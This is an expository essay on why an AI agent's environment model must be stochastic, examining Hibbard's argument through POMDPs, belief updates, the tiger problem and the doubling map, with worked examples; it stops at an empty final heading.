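# Why an AI agent's model of its environment must be stochastic

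## The agent, its environment and the argument for probabilities

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations of its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. The word covers thermostats, chess programs, robots and people. The agent's environment is everything that produces further observations in response to its actions. An agent can choose well by predicting what it would observe after each available action, and its environment model is whatever it uses to make these predictions. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a mathematical study of how future AI systems would behave, Bill Hibbard (2015) argues that this model must be *stochastic*, meaning that it must assign a probability to each possible observation instead of predicting a single one. His reasons are that physics is fundamentally uncertain and that an agent observes only part of its environment.

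### A robot at a closed door

*Prototypical Applications*, an early section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes the book's running example, a robot that carries parcels and drinks between offices and laboratories. The robot receives input from sensors such as cameras, sonar and touch sensors, and it outputs motor commands. It can push doors but not pull them, and it needs keys to enter the rooms.

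Suppose this robot reaches a closed door with a parcel for someone on the other side. Its possible actions are to push, wait or leave. After it acts, its sensors deliver an observation (the door has moved or it has not), and then it must act again. Hibbard divides this loop into discrete time steps. At step t the agent sends an action a_t and receives an observation o_t, each from a finite set. The *interaction history* h is the sequence a_1, o_1, ..., a_t, o_t of all actions and observations so far. Hibbard justifies discrete steps by arguing that computers already work in steps, and that in a universe with finite information content, sufficiently fine steps need not miss anything.

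Apart from what a designer built in, the agent can base its choices only on the history. Russell and Norvig make a similar point in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook: an agent's choice can depend on everything it has perceived so far, but not on anything it hasn't perceived. Their history contains only perceptions, while Hibbard's also includes the agent's actions. The actions matter for prediction, because seeing that a door is still shut gives the agent useful information if it has just pushed the door, but almost none if it has only waited.

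Hibbard writes the environment model as ρ, where ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observation o after history h and action a. A *deterministic model* gives exactly one next observation for each history and action, while a *stochastic model* gives a probability to each possible next observation.

An exercise in *Class Meeting 03*, a page from a University of Chicago robotics course, describes a robot whose push opens a closed door with probability 0.8. The robot's camera reads an open door as open with probability 0.6, and a closed door as open with probability 0.2. After pushing a closed door, the robot should expect the reading "open" with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, and "closed" with probability 0.48. A deterministic model would have to predict one reading, and over many such doors either prediction would be wrong about half the time.

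The exercise assumes that a push opens a door with probability 0.8, and two different buildings could produce that number. In one, a fifth of the doors are locked and a push always opens the others, so nothing random happens when the robot pushes. Whether a door is locked is part of the *hidden state*, the facts about the environment that affect future observations but that the current observation does not show. In the other building no door is locked, but the robot's wheels slip on one push in five, with no discernible pattern. The right forecast for the first push at an unfamiliar door is the same in both buildings. If that push fails, a second push at the same door will also fail in the building with locks, but still has a 0.8 chance of success in the building where the wheels slip. A probability in the agent's model therefore does not by itself reveal the source of the uncertainty, though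 a longer history may.

*Agent Design Space*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, treats these two problems separately. An environment is *partially observable* when the agent does not directly observe its state, either because many states produce the same sensor readings or because the readings are misleading. The delivery robot looking down a corridor cannot tell who is behind the doors, or even exactly where it is. Uncertainty about the effects of actions is a separate dimension, which the book illustrates with wheel slippage, among other examples. The two are not fully separate, however, because *Agent Design Space* also points out that, under partial observability, one can model a stochastic system as a deterministic one whose effects depend on unobserved features. For example, a model could treat the wheel's slipping as the deterministic effect of a patch of polish that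 the camera doesn't detect.

Poole and Mackworth apply "deterministic" to the step from one state to the next, while a deterministic model in the sense above fixes the next *observation* from the history. The building with the locks is deterministic in their sense, but no deterministic model could correctly predict, from what the robot has observed, the result of the first push at every door.

Two more terms classify uncertainty by whether learning more would remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that more information would remove, such as uncertainty about a lock. *Aleatoric uncertainty*, from the Latin for dice, remains however much the agent learns. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) observes that a die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic information, and counts as aleatoric only for models too coarse to track that information.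 The paper contrasts this with radioactive decay, which no richer model can make deterministic under standard quantum mechanics. "Aleatoric" therefore covers both uncertainty due to a particular model's limits and uncertainty that physical law makes impossible to remove.

"More information" also needs a precise meaning, because observations reduce an agent's uncertainty only if they bear on what it is trying to predict. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places to look and one hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Observations at the first place are fair coin flips independent of the bit, while an observation at the second place reveals the bit exactly. An agent that must predict what it would see at the second place, but collects data only at the first, is as uncertain after a million observations as it was at the start, although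 a single look at the second place would remove its uncertainty. Similarly, the robot could watch the corridor all week without learning whether the storeroom is locked, but it could find out by pushing the door once.

Young still classes this uncertainty as epistemic, and concludes that whether an agent can reduce an uncertainty depends on which observations it can collect. It is therefore safest to call uncertainty aleatoric only relative to a stated set of possible observations. Uncertainty about the storeroom lock is aleatoric for a robot confined to the corridor but epistemic for one that is free to push the door.

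The choice of model can also move the boundary. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in agents that run on large language models, describes a dispute over the error that remains when the chosen class of models is too simple. One school calls this error aleatoric because it is irreducible within the class, while another replies that a better class would remove it. For example, a robot that keeps a single success rate for all doors, locked and unlocked, will always have this error.

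### Hibbard's argument

Hibbard's argument takes up one paragraph, at the end of the introduction to his second chapter. He does not number its steps, but they come to this:

1. At its deepest level the universe works by quantum mechanics, and so it is fundamentally uncertain.
2. The agent's observations show it only part of the environment.
3. The agent's predictions are therefore uncertain. Hibbard's example is the cosmic rays that reach the earth from other stars, which we have no way to predict.
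4. Uncertain predictions must take the form of probabilities.
5. So the agent's environment model is stochastic.

Premises 1 and 2 are independent, and either might be enough to establish step 3. In a deterministic world without quantum mechanics, the robot still couldn't see the lock. If the standard account of radioactive decay is right, even an agent with a complete view of its environment couldn't predict when a given atom will decay. A critic who wants to block step 3 therefore has to address both premises, and someone who distrusts arguments from physics can drop premise 1 and rely on premise 2.

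The two premises, however, involve different kinds of uncertainty. Better sensors or further exploration may reduce uncertainty from the agent's partial view, but on the standard account they would not reduce uncertainty from quantum mechanics.

It is unclear how much Hibbard relies on each premise. He links the uncertainty of predictions directly to the agent's partial view, and less directly to physics. The cosmic rays could illustrate either premise, since they come from places the agent doesn't observe and their arrival may also involve quantum chance. When he introduces ρ on the following page, he keeps only the conclusion that predictions are uncertain. In his fourth chapter he mentions only the partial view, saying that his framework corresponds to a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) because the agent lacks knowledge of the entire environment. A POMDP is a model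 with hidden states, actions, probabilities for moving between states, and probabilities for what the agent observes, all of which appear in the door exercise. Hibbard probably bases his argument mainly on partial observability and uses physics as additional support.

Russell and Norvig reach a conclusion similar to step 3 without relying on small-scale physics. They write that omniscience is impossible in reality and give the example of a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, finds no traffic nearby and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes him. They do not think he was irrational to cross, because he acted on what he had perceived, and he had not perceived the falling door.

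Hibbard leaves out step 4. He goes straight from uncertain predictions to the conclusion that the model "must be expressed as probabilities for the observations it receives". But an uncertain agent could instead make a single best guess, or list the possible outcomes without attaching numbers, for example that a pushed door will be either open or closed. Russell and Norvig call a model stochastic if it deals explicitly in probabilities and "nondeterministic" if it lists the possibilities without quantifying them, according to Alex's Notes' *Task Environments*, a reader's notes that quote their book. By that usage, steps 1 to 3 establish at most that the agent's model cannot safely be deterministic, not that it must be stochastic.

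Not everyone in the field takes the missing step for granted, either. Thrun (2000) argues for probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics*, but his "central conjecture" is that a robot which represents its own uncertainty, and acts accordingly, will do better than one which does not. He adds that probabilistic approaches are typically more robust when sensors are limited or noisy and when the environment changes. This is a claim about performance that experiments could count against, and it is weaker than Hibbard's claim that the model "must" be stochastic.

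He does have a use for the probabilities. Shortly before the argument, he describes a police robot deciding whether to shoot at a gunman. The robot multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the larger total. It could not do this with only a list of outcomes. This is a good reason to want probabilities if one already accepts that agents should choose this way, so the case for probabilities depends partly on justifying that rule.

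### Three claims in one phrase

"The model must be stochastic" can be read as three different claims. The first is that even the complete state of the environment, together with the agent's action, does not determine what happens next. The second is that the agent, given its history and a proposed action, should spread probability over the possible observations. The third is that each hypothesis in the agent's model, meaning each candidate account of how the environment works, must itself contain chance.

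In the building with the locked doors, the claim about forecasts is true and the other two are false. The doors involve no randomness, yet the right forecast for a first push is still 0.8 for open and 0.2 for closed. The robot can arrive at that forecast from two hypotheses, "this door is locked" and "this door is unlocked", each of which predicts a single outcome with certainty. The probabilities come entirely from the weights, 0.2 and 0.8, that the robot puts on the two hypotheses.

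Randomness in the world would not be enough to show that an agent's hypotheses must be stochastic. In the building where its wheels slip, a robot could consider many deterministic hypotheses, each listing in advance exactly which pushes will slip. With suitable weights, these hypotheses can together still give a forecast of 0.8.

Hibbard's conclusion is the claim about forecasts, that the agent's model must give probabilities for observations. Randomness in the world is premise 1 of his argument, but the clockwork case shows that the conclusion might hold without it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, by Marcus Hutter, describes a probabilistic environment by the conditional probability μ of the agent's inputs given its outputs, and adds that most if not all environments are of this type. Hutter's μ describes the environment itself, but is easy to confuse with Hibbard's ρ, which the agent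 uses to make predictions and which can be stochastic whether or not the environment is.

Hibbard does not make the claim about hypotheses, and his third chapter contains a counterexample to it. There he presents Hutter's design for an ideal agent, which considers every computer program that would have reproduced its observations so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. The machine that runs the programs is deterministic, but Hibbard remarks that the agent's environment model is still stochastic because it is a distribution over programs. In his fourth chapter he prefers programs that can draw random numbers, so a single hypothesis may include randomness. Even there, one of his proofs relies on a deterministic candidate program, a lookup table that plays back the recorded observations in order, each with probability 1.

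## Probability distributions over interaction histories

Hibbard's environment model "takes the form of a probability distribution over interaction histories". It is a function ρ: H → [0, 1], where H is the set of all finite interaction histories. The function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history, such as "pushed, saw the door closed, pushed again, saw it open".

When the agent has to act, it needs something slightly different, namely the probability of each observation that might come next. Suppose the history so far is h and the agent is considering action a. For each possible observation o, write hao for the history that extends h by a and then o. Only one of these extended histories can happen, so the forecast for o is its share of their total:

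ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / Σ ρ(hao′)

The sum in Hibbard's equation 2.1 runs over every possible observation o′. For a self-driving car, the action a might be driving down a certain street, and the observation o might be seeing Bud's Diner on the right. He expects ρ in such a system to require a massive database and millions of lines of code.

We can apply the formula to the two buildings from the previous section. Assume the robot's camera is now perfect and its first push has failed, which has probability 0.2 in both buildings. In the building where a fifth of the doors are locked, a second push is certain to fail too. The history "push, closed, push, open" therefore has probability 0, "push, closed, push, closed" has probability 0.2, and the forecast for "open" is 0 / 0.2 = 0. In the building where the wheels slip, the same two histories have probabilities 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,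 so the forecast is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8.

### The model gives no probabilities to actions

The phrase "probability distribution over interaction histories" is easy to misread as an ordinary joint distribution over the actions and observations in a history. The probabilities of all histories of a given length would then add up to 1, and the distribution would have to include the probability that the robot pushes instead of waiting.

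ρ includes nothing of the kind. For the programs that Hibbard uses as environment models, the probabilities add up to 1 separately for each fixed sequence of actions. If the robot can push, wait or leave, the probabilities of all one-step histories therefore add up to 3, and those of all two-step histories to 9. When Hibbard later needs an ordinary distribution over histories of length n, he divides by the number of possible action sequences, which amounts to assuming that the agent picks its actions uniformly at random.

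*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines an environment as a function that takes a history and an action and returns a distribution over the next percept, meaning an observation together with a reward. The action works like an index that selects one distribution from a family. Leike finds the older name for these objects, "chronological conditional semimeasures", confusing because "the environment is *not* a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts". (A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1.) An ordinary conditional probability P(o | a) is P(a, o) divided by P(a), but an environment does not define P(a).

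We can define a joint distribution over histories only after adding a *policy* π, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. Leike calculates the probability of a whole history by multiplying together the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each percept. A robot that always pushes and a robot that always waits can therefore have very different histories in the same environment ρ.

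However, the probabilities must do more than add up to 1 for each action sequence. A model could give the first push a 0.8 probability of success if the robot's *second* action will be to wait, and 0.5 if it will be to leave. The probabilities would still add up to 1 for each pair of actions, but the robot couldn't forecast the result of its first push without first deciding what to do afterwards.

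Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, rules out such models by requiring probability distributions to be *chronological*: the sum over the last observation must not depend on the last action. In Hibbard's notation,

Σ ρ(hao) = ρ(h), for every action a,

where the sum runs over the observations o. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, explain the condition as the natural constraint that an action has no effect on earlier perceptions. They set ρ to 1 for the empty history, and then the total for any fixed action sequence has to be 1, as one can check by summing out the observations from the last to the first.

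The chronological condition also simplifies equation 2.1 by making the denominator ρ(h), so the forecast is ρ(hao) / ρ(h). Multiplying the successive forecasts along a history gives that history's probability. Hibbard does not state the condition when he defines ρ, but his programs satisfy it because they produce each observation before they receive the next action.

### Why a joint distribution can mislead

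Each kind of model can be converted into the other, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives both conversions. An environment model becomes a joint distribution once the actions are given probabilities, which can be uniform or anything else. To convert a joint distribution into an environment model, one keeps only the factors for the percepts.

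The second conversion can go wrong if the joint distribution describes somebody else's behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns the joint distribution of the expert's choices and their results. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is then picks a box at random and uses the model to predict what it will find. In the expert's data, the opened box always contains the prize, so the model predicts a prize with probability 1 whichever box the agent picked, when the correct probability is 1/2.

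The joint model mistakenly treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prize's location, θ. It averages over θ using P(θ | a), the probability of each location given that the *expert* chose a. It should use P(θ), because the agent chose without knowing θ. The delivery robot would make the same mistake if it learned from the records of a caretaker who knows which doors are locked and never pushes them. Every push in the records opens a door, so the robot would forecast success with probability 1 instead of 0.8.

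This problem arises only when whoever generated the actions in the data knew more than the agent does. If the actions depended only on history that the agent can also see, they carry no further information about the hidden state, and conditioning on them is harmless.

Wyeth and Hutter find a different failure that involves no expert. They consider an environment that returns the agent's last action as the next percept. Their agent uses a very general joint model, which averages over programs for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, this model never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match the action, even though the rule is simple. The corresponding model that takes actions as given does learn the rule.

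The failure may not occur in practice, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether an agent using the joint model would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 restores learning in deterministic environments.

Hibbard's ρ predicts only observations, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent surrounded by others who are predicting it should predict its own actions too. The paper points out that current AI agents built on foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) already predict both actions and percepts.

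### A program with two hidden states

Hibbard calculates the probability of the history (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1) under two small programs that could serve as environment models. Both programs have actions a and b and observations 0 and 1. The simpler one ignores the agent's actions and produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at every step, so the history's probability is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

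The other program has two internal states, s0 and s1, which the agent cannot see, and it starts in s0. Each column below gives the current state and the agent's action, and each row gives the next state and the observation.

| | s0, a | s0, b | s1, a | s1, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| s0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| s1, 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| s1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

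To find the probability of the same history, we have to add up all the paths through the hidden states that could have produced it:

1. The agent does a and sees 1. The program stays in s0 with probability 0.3 or moves to s1 with probability 0.5.
2. The agent does a again and sees 0. From s0 this has probability 0.2, and from s1 it is certain. Either way the program ends up in s0.
3. The agent does b and sees 1. From s0 this has probability 0.4, and the program moves to s1.

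The path s0, s0, s0, s1 has probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024, and the path s0, s1, s0, s1 has probability 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2. The program can follow only one of them, so the history's probability is 0.024 + 0.2 = 0.224.

The same table gives forecasts. Suppose the agent has done a and seen 1, and is about to do a again. The history (a, 1) has probability 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and (a, 1, a, 0) has probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.56. The forecast for observation 0 is therefore 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for observation 1. Multiplying the forecasts along the full history gives its probability, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224.

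We can also check the chronological condition. If the second action is a, the two possible continuations of (a, 1) have probabilities 0.56 and 0.24. If it is b, the probabilities are 0.43 and 0.37. Both pairs add up to 0.8, so the second action does not affect the probability of the first observation.

The forecast of 0.7 combines uncertainty about the state with uncertainty from the program's random choices in s0. An agent that could see the state would forecast observation 0 with probability 0.2 in s0 and probability 1 in s1.

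### Why the model needs the whole history

The latest observation and the next action are not enough to predict this program's next output. If the agent starts with action b and sees 1, the program must be in s1, and doing action a next will certainly produce 0. If the agent starts with action a and sees 1, doing action a again produces 0 with probability only 0.7, even though the latest observation and the next action are the same as in the first case.

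Remembering the latest action as well would not be enough, because two histories that both end with b and 1 can give different probabilities for the next observation. After (b, 1), doing a produces 0 with probability 1. After (b, 1, b, 1), the program is in s0 with probability 0.6 and in s1 with probability 0.4, so doing a produces 0 with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.52.

In some environments, an agent doesn't need to remember the whole history. Leike lists *multi-armed bandits*, where the next reward depends only on the latest action, and *Markov decision processes*, where the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. For Hibbard's two-state program, the agent could replace the history with its belief state, the probabilities it assigns to s0 and s1. But Leike says that in the general problem, no summary simpler than the history is guaranteed to keep everything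 relevant about the past.

Using whole histories also avoids assumptions that an agent may not be able to justify. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) treats each complete history as a separate state, so it does not have to assume that the environment's rules stay the same over time or that the agent can see everything relevant. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, so it is risky to rely on what happened "last time" in a given state.

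No complete history repeats within an agent's lifetime, so the agent cannot estimate ρ by counting how often each observation followed a given history. There are also far too many histories to list, since two actions and two observations give 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, histories of length 20. Any usable ρ must therefore come from something more compact that generalises across histories, such as the four-row table above.

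### Deterministic models as a special case

The definition of ρ allows deterministic models, in which every forecast ρ(o | ha) is 0 or 1. The probability of a history is a product of these forecasts, so it is also 0 or 1, and for each sequence of actions exactly one sequence of observations has probability 1.

Using Hibbard's notation therefore does not settle whether the agent's model must be stochastic. That claim excludes something only if it means that some forecasts lie strictly between 0 and 1. The notation also leaves open whether such forecasts reflect chance in the environment or only the agent's ignorance. Hutter allows both readings, and his derivation works under either.

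Replacing the largest entry in each column of the two-state program with 1 and the others with 0 makes the program deterministic. The tie in the last column can be broken either way. If the agent does a, a and b, the new program always produces 1, 0 and 1, so it assigns the history (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1) probability 1, where the original assigned it 0.224. The deterministic program fits that history better, but it assigns probability 0 to every other sequence of observations that could follow those actions. If the original program is the true environment, one of those other sequences occurs with probability 0.776.

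After such a surprise, equation 2.1 is undefined, because its numerator and denominator are both 0. Veness and colleagues therefore define forecasts only after histories with positive probability. Leike's definition, a function from histories and actions to distributions, can still give a forecast, but from a model that the agent's observations have already refuted. He notes that a single unexpected percept rules out a deterministic environment, while an unlikely percept only lowers the agent's confidence in a stochastic one.

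## How hidden state makes a deterministic world unpredictable

An agent's forecasts can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even if nothing in its environment happens by chance. In the building with locked doors, the robot's first forecast is 0.8 only because it doesn't know whether the door is locked, and it finds out with one push. The environment's laws, the agent's sensors and what the agent knows at the start determine how much uncertainty a hidden state causes and how long that uncertainty lasts.

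### The partially observable Markov decision process

Researchers usually study hidden state with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explains the idea with a frog that jumps between lily pads. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the frog always knows which pad it is on. In a POMDP, fog covers the pond, so the frog isn't certain where it is, though it can get some information before it jumps.

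Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by six things:

- a finite set S of states of the world
- a finite set A of actions
- a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′
- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for doing a in state s
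- a finite set Ω of observations
- an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has taken the world to state s′

The rewards matter for choosing actions but not for predicting observations. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so knowing earlier states would not improve the prediction. The laws are deterministic if every value of T is 0 or 1, and the sensor is deterministic if every value of O is 0 or 1.

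The idea comes from the mathematics of control. According to Monahan, Shiryaev and Dynkin were the first to study how to control a random process without full information about its state, and Drake developed the first explicit partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Striebel then proved that a controller can replace its history with a list of probabilities for the states. At about the same time, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Aoki and Åström, 1965) formulated POMDPs with a finite number of steps. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) outlined an algorithm for finding the best actions in such problems.

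*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) brought the approach from operations research into artificial intelligence. The same researchers gave a fuller account in 1998 and acknowledged that their exact algorithm becomes impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

Hibbard remarks that the programs he uses as environment models correspond to POMDPs. The state is the content of the program's memory, so a program with n bits of memory has up to 2^n states. One difference is that Hibbard's two-state program picks its next state and its observation together, so the observation can depend on the state the program has just left. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that such a model can be converted into a POMDP by enlarging the set of states. Four states are enough for Hibbard's program, one for each pair of an internal state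 and the observation just produced.

The more important difference is that POMDP theory, as Monahan notes, assumes the decision maker knows T and O and is uncertain only about the current state, while Hibbard's agent must also work out which program it is interacting with.

### Updating a belief

The agent's belief state b assigns a probability b(s) to each state s. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building whose belief state gives nearly all the probability to the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and a small probability to being on the fifth floor. A single estimated position with a margin of error could not represent this distribution.

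After action a and observation o, the agent's new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over all states s. The sum is the probability that the action has brought the world to s′, before the agent takes the new observation into account. It adds up all the states from which the world could have come, each weighted by the agent's belief in it. The factor O(s′, a, o) then raises the belief in states that make the observation likely, and eliminates states that make it impossible. The denominator is the total of the numerators for all the states s′, so dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

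The denominator, Pr(o | a, b), which Kaelbling and colleagues treat as a normalising factor, is also the agent's forecast. It is the probability of observation o given action a and the agent's prior beliefs b, so it equals ρ(o | ha) in Hibbard's notation.

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of four squares with a goal at square 3. The agent can tell whether it is at the goal, but the other squares look alike. Each move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. If the end of the row blocks a move, the agent stays where it is. At the start, the agent assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of squares 1, 2 and 4.

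Suppose the agent moves east. It could reach the goal from square 2 if the move succeeds, or from square 4 if the move fails, so the probability it assigns to seeing the goal is 1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 1/3. If it doesn't see the goal, its belief becomes 0.1 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. After another move east without seeing the goal, these beliefs become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent can now use these three numbers in place of its history.

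If its moves were perfectly reliable, the agent would be certain of its position after the same two steps. The first step would leave only squares 2 and 4 as possibilities, and the second would leave only square 4. Because its moves are unreliable, the agent gives all three squares some probability until it sees the goal.

### A lamp and a tiger

An agent watches a lamp that alternates between on and off at each step, but doesn't know which state it starts in. The lamp and the agent's sensor are both deterministic. The agent gives each starting phase a probability of 0.5, so its first forecast is 0.5 for "on". If it then sees the lamp on, it gives the matching phase a probability of 1, and every later forecast is 0 or 1.

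A lamp that repeats the pattern on, off, off is slightly harder to predict, because the two "off" steps look the same. The environment is therefore still partially observable, but an agent can always tell where the lamp is in its cycle from two consecutive looks.

An agent may know the full state of its environment without observing it. Kaelbling and colleagues note that traditional planning programs typically use no observations, yet one can regard them as having complete knowledge of the state, because they start from a known state and their actions have deterministic effects. Hibbard's inference from a partial view to uncertain predictions is therefore not valid as it stands. For its predictions to be uncertain, the agent must also be ignorant of some hidden fact that affects what it will observe next.

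In the *tiger problem*, another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen for the tiger. Listening indicates the tiger's door with probability 0.85 and the other door with probability 0.15. The tiger doesn't move while the agent listens.

The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. If it hears the tiger on the left, the numerators in the update formula are 0.85 × 0.5 for left and 0.15 × 0.5 for right, so its belief rises to 0.85. If it hears the tiger on the left again, the numerators are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief rises to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97.

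| Signals so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Forecast that the next signal is "left" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| left | 0.85 | 0.745 |
| left, left | 0.970 | 0.829 |
| left, left, left | 0.995 | 0.846 |
| left, right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each "left" signal multiplies the odds of left by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, and each "right" signal divides them by the same amount. The belief can therefore get as close to certainty as we like, but never reach it. Listening carries a small penalty, so the agent must also decide when to stop. Kaelbling and colleagues also consider a sensor that is right only 65% of the time. Two agreeing signals from that sensor would raise the belief only to about 0.78.

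An agent can learn where the tiger is by listening, but it still can't predict when the sensor will be wrong. The sensor reports the wrong side 15% of the time, so the forecasts in the last column approach 0.85 instead of 1.

The tiger problem therefore includes chance, though only in the sensor. We could remove this chance by adding more hidden state, such as a list, fixed in advance, of which signals will be wrong. The list would have to be infinite, because an agent that kept listening would reach the end of any finite list. The state could still include it, since a single real number can encode an infinite list in its digits.

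### A deterministic coin

Let x be a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. At each step, the environment doubles x and drops the whole-number part. This rule is the *doubling map*, x → 2x mod 1. The agent's only sensor shows 1 if x is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If x starts at 0.3, it becomes 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again, so the sensor shows 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

The law and the sensor are deterministic. Now suppose that the agent has a uniform belief about the starting point, meaning that the probability it gives to any interval is the interval's length. Its observations are then exactly like flips of a fair coin, for ever. The proof uses binary digits:

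1. Write the starting point as 0.b1b2b3..., where each digit is 0 or 1. (Some numbers can be written in two ways, and for these we choose the version that ends in zeros.) The digit b1 is worth 1/2, so x is at least 1/2 exactly when b1 is 1. The first reading is therefore b1.
2. Doubling x moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part removes b1. This leaves 0.b2b3b4..., so the second reading is b2 and the nth reading is bn.
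3. The starting points that begin with a particular string of n digits form an interval of length 1/2^n. Every string of n readings therefore has probability 1/2^n.
4. After any n readings, the forecast that the next one will be 1 is 1/2^(n+1) divided by 1/2^n, which is 1/2.

Partial observability can therefore make an agent's forecasts stochastic even when the environment's laws are deterministic, but the lamp shows that it doesn't always.

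After n readings, the agent knows where x *started* to within 1/2^n. But each doubling discards the digit the agent has just seen and leaves only digits it has never seen, so its belief about where x is *now* is uniform again, as it was at the beginning.

This is an example of *sensitivity to initial conditions*, where small differences between starting points grow rapidly. Under the doubling map, two starting points a millionth apart will be about a quarter of the interval apart after 18 steps. An agent that knows the first 20 binary digits of x, a precision of about one millionth, can forecast the first 20 readings perfectly but can't do better than chance after that. Measuring x a million times more precisely would extend its perfect forecasts by only another 20 readings.

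A permanently better sensor would not make the forecasts deterministic either. If the sensor always showed the first 20 digits of x, the agent would know 19 digits of its next reading in advance. The last digit would still be a fair coin flip, so every reading would have two equally likely successors. The same is true for any finite number of digits.

The probabilities come entirely from the agent's belief about the starting point x, just as the forecast of 0.8 came from the robot's belief about the lock. But the result does not depend much on that belief being uniform. If the belief has some other density that varies smoothly and is positive everywhere, the readings soon confine x to an interval so short that the density is almost constant across it, so the forecasts still approach 1/2.

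The result fails if the agent gives positive probability to particular starting points. An agent that suspects x started at exactly 0.3 will grow more confident as it receives the readings 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and will eventually forecast each new reading with near certainty. The agent's uncertainty under the doubling map therefore depends on its initial beliefs.

### How long a finite world can stay uncertain

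The doubling map needs a number with infinitely many digits, but Hibbard argues that our universe is finite. He cites Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, and suggests that a limit of 10^124 bits will remain valid for a trillion years. In a finite world with deterministic laws and a deterministic sensor, the agent's forecasts must eventually stop being uncertain.

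Suppose the world has N possible starting states, which the agent considers equally likely. For any sequence of actions, each starting state produces exactly one sequence of observations. So the probability of the agent's history is the fraction of starting states that would have produced it, which is at least 1/N. The probability of the history is also the product of the agent's forecasts for the observations it received. Each observation to which the agent gave a probability of 1/2 or less at least halves this product, so there can be at most log2 N such observations.

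For example, suppose each of a building's 100 doors is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. There are 2^100 possible starting states, so this can happen to the robot at most 100 times, however long it works there. Similarly, a computer that stores x to 53 binary places and applies the doubling map will reach 0 within 53 steps, and the sensor will show 0 from then on.

A universe of 10^124 bits can supply at most 10^124 unpredictable coin flips. At a billion flips per second, an agent would observe only about 3 × 10^28 in a trillion years. A finite deterministic world could therefore supply enough coin flips for any realistic agent, although an endless sequence of them is an idealisation.

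In such a world, an agent can determine the current state from its history once every starting state that fits the history leads to the same current state. This happens with the lamp, and with the four squares when the moves are reliable. It may never happen if the agent avoids the actions that would distinguish the remaining possibilities, as when a robot watches the corridor all week and never pushes the storeroom door.

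If the sensor makes random errors, as in the tiger problem, the agent may become more certain of the state from its history but never know it for sure. If the state also changes at random, the agent may not stay certain. For example, an agent that sees the goal at square 3 knows exactly where it is, but after one more unreliable move east it could be in square 2 or square 4.

### Forecasts without hidden states

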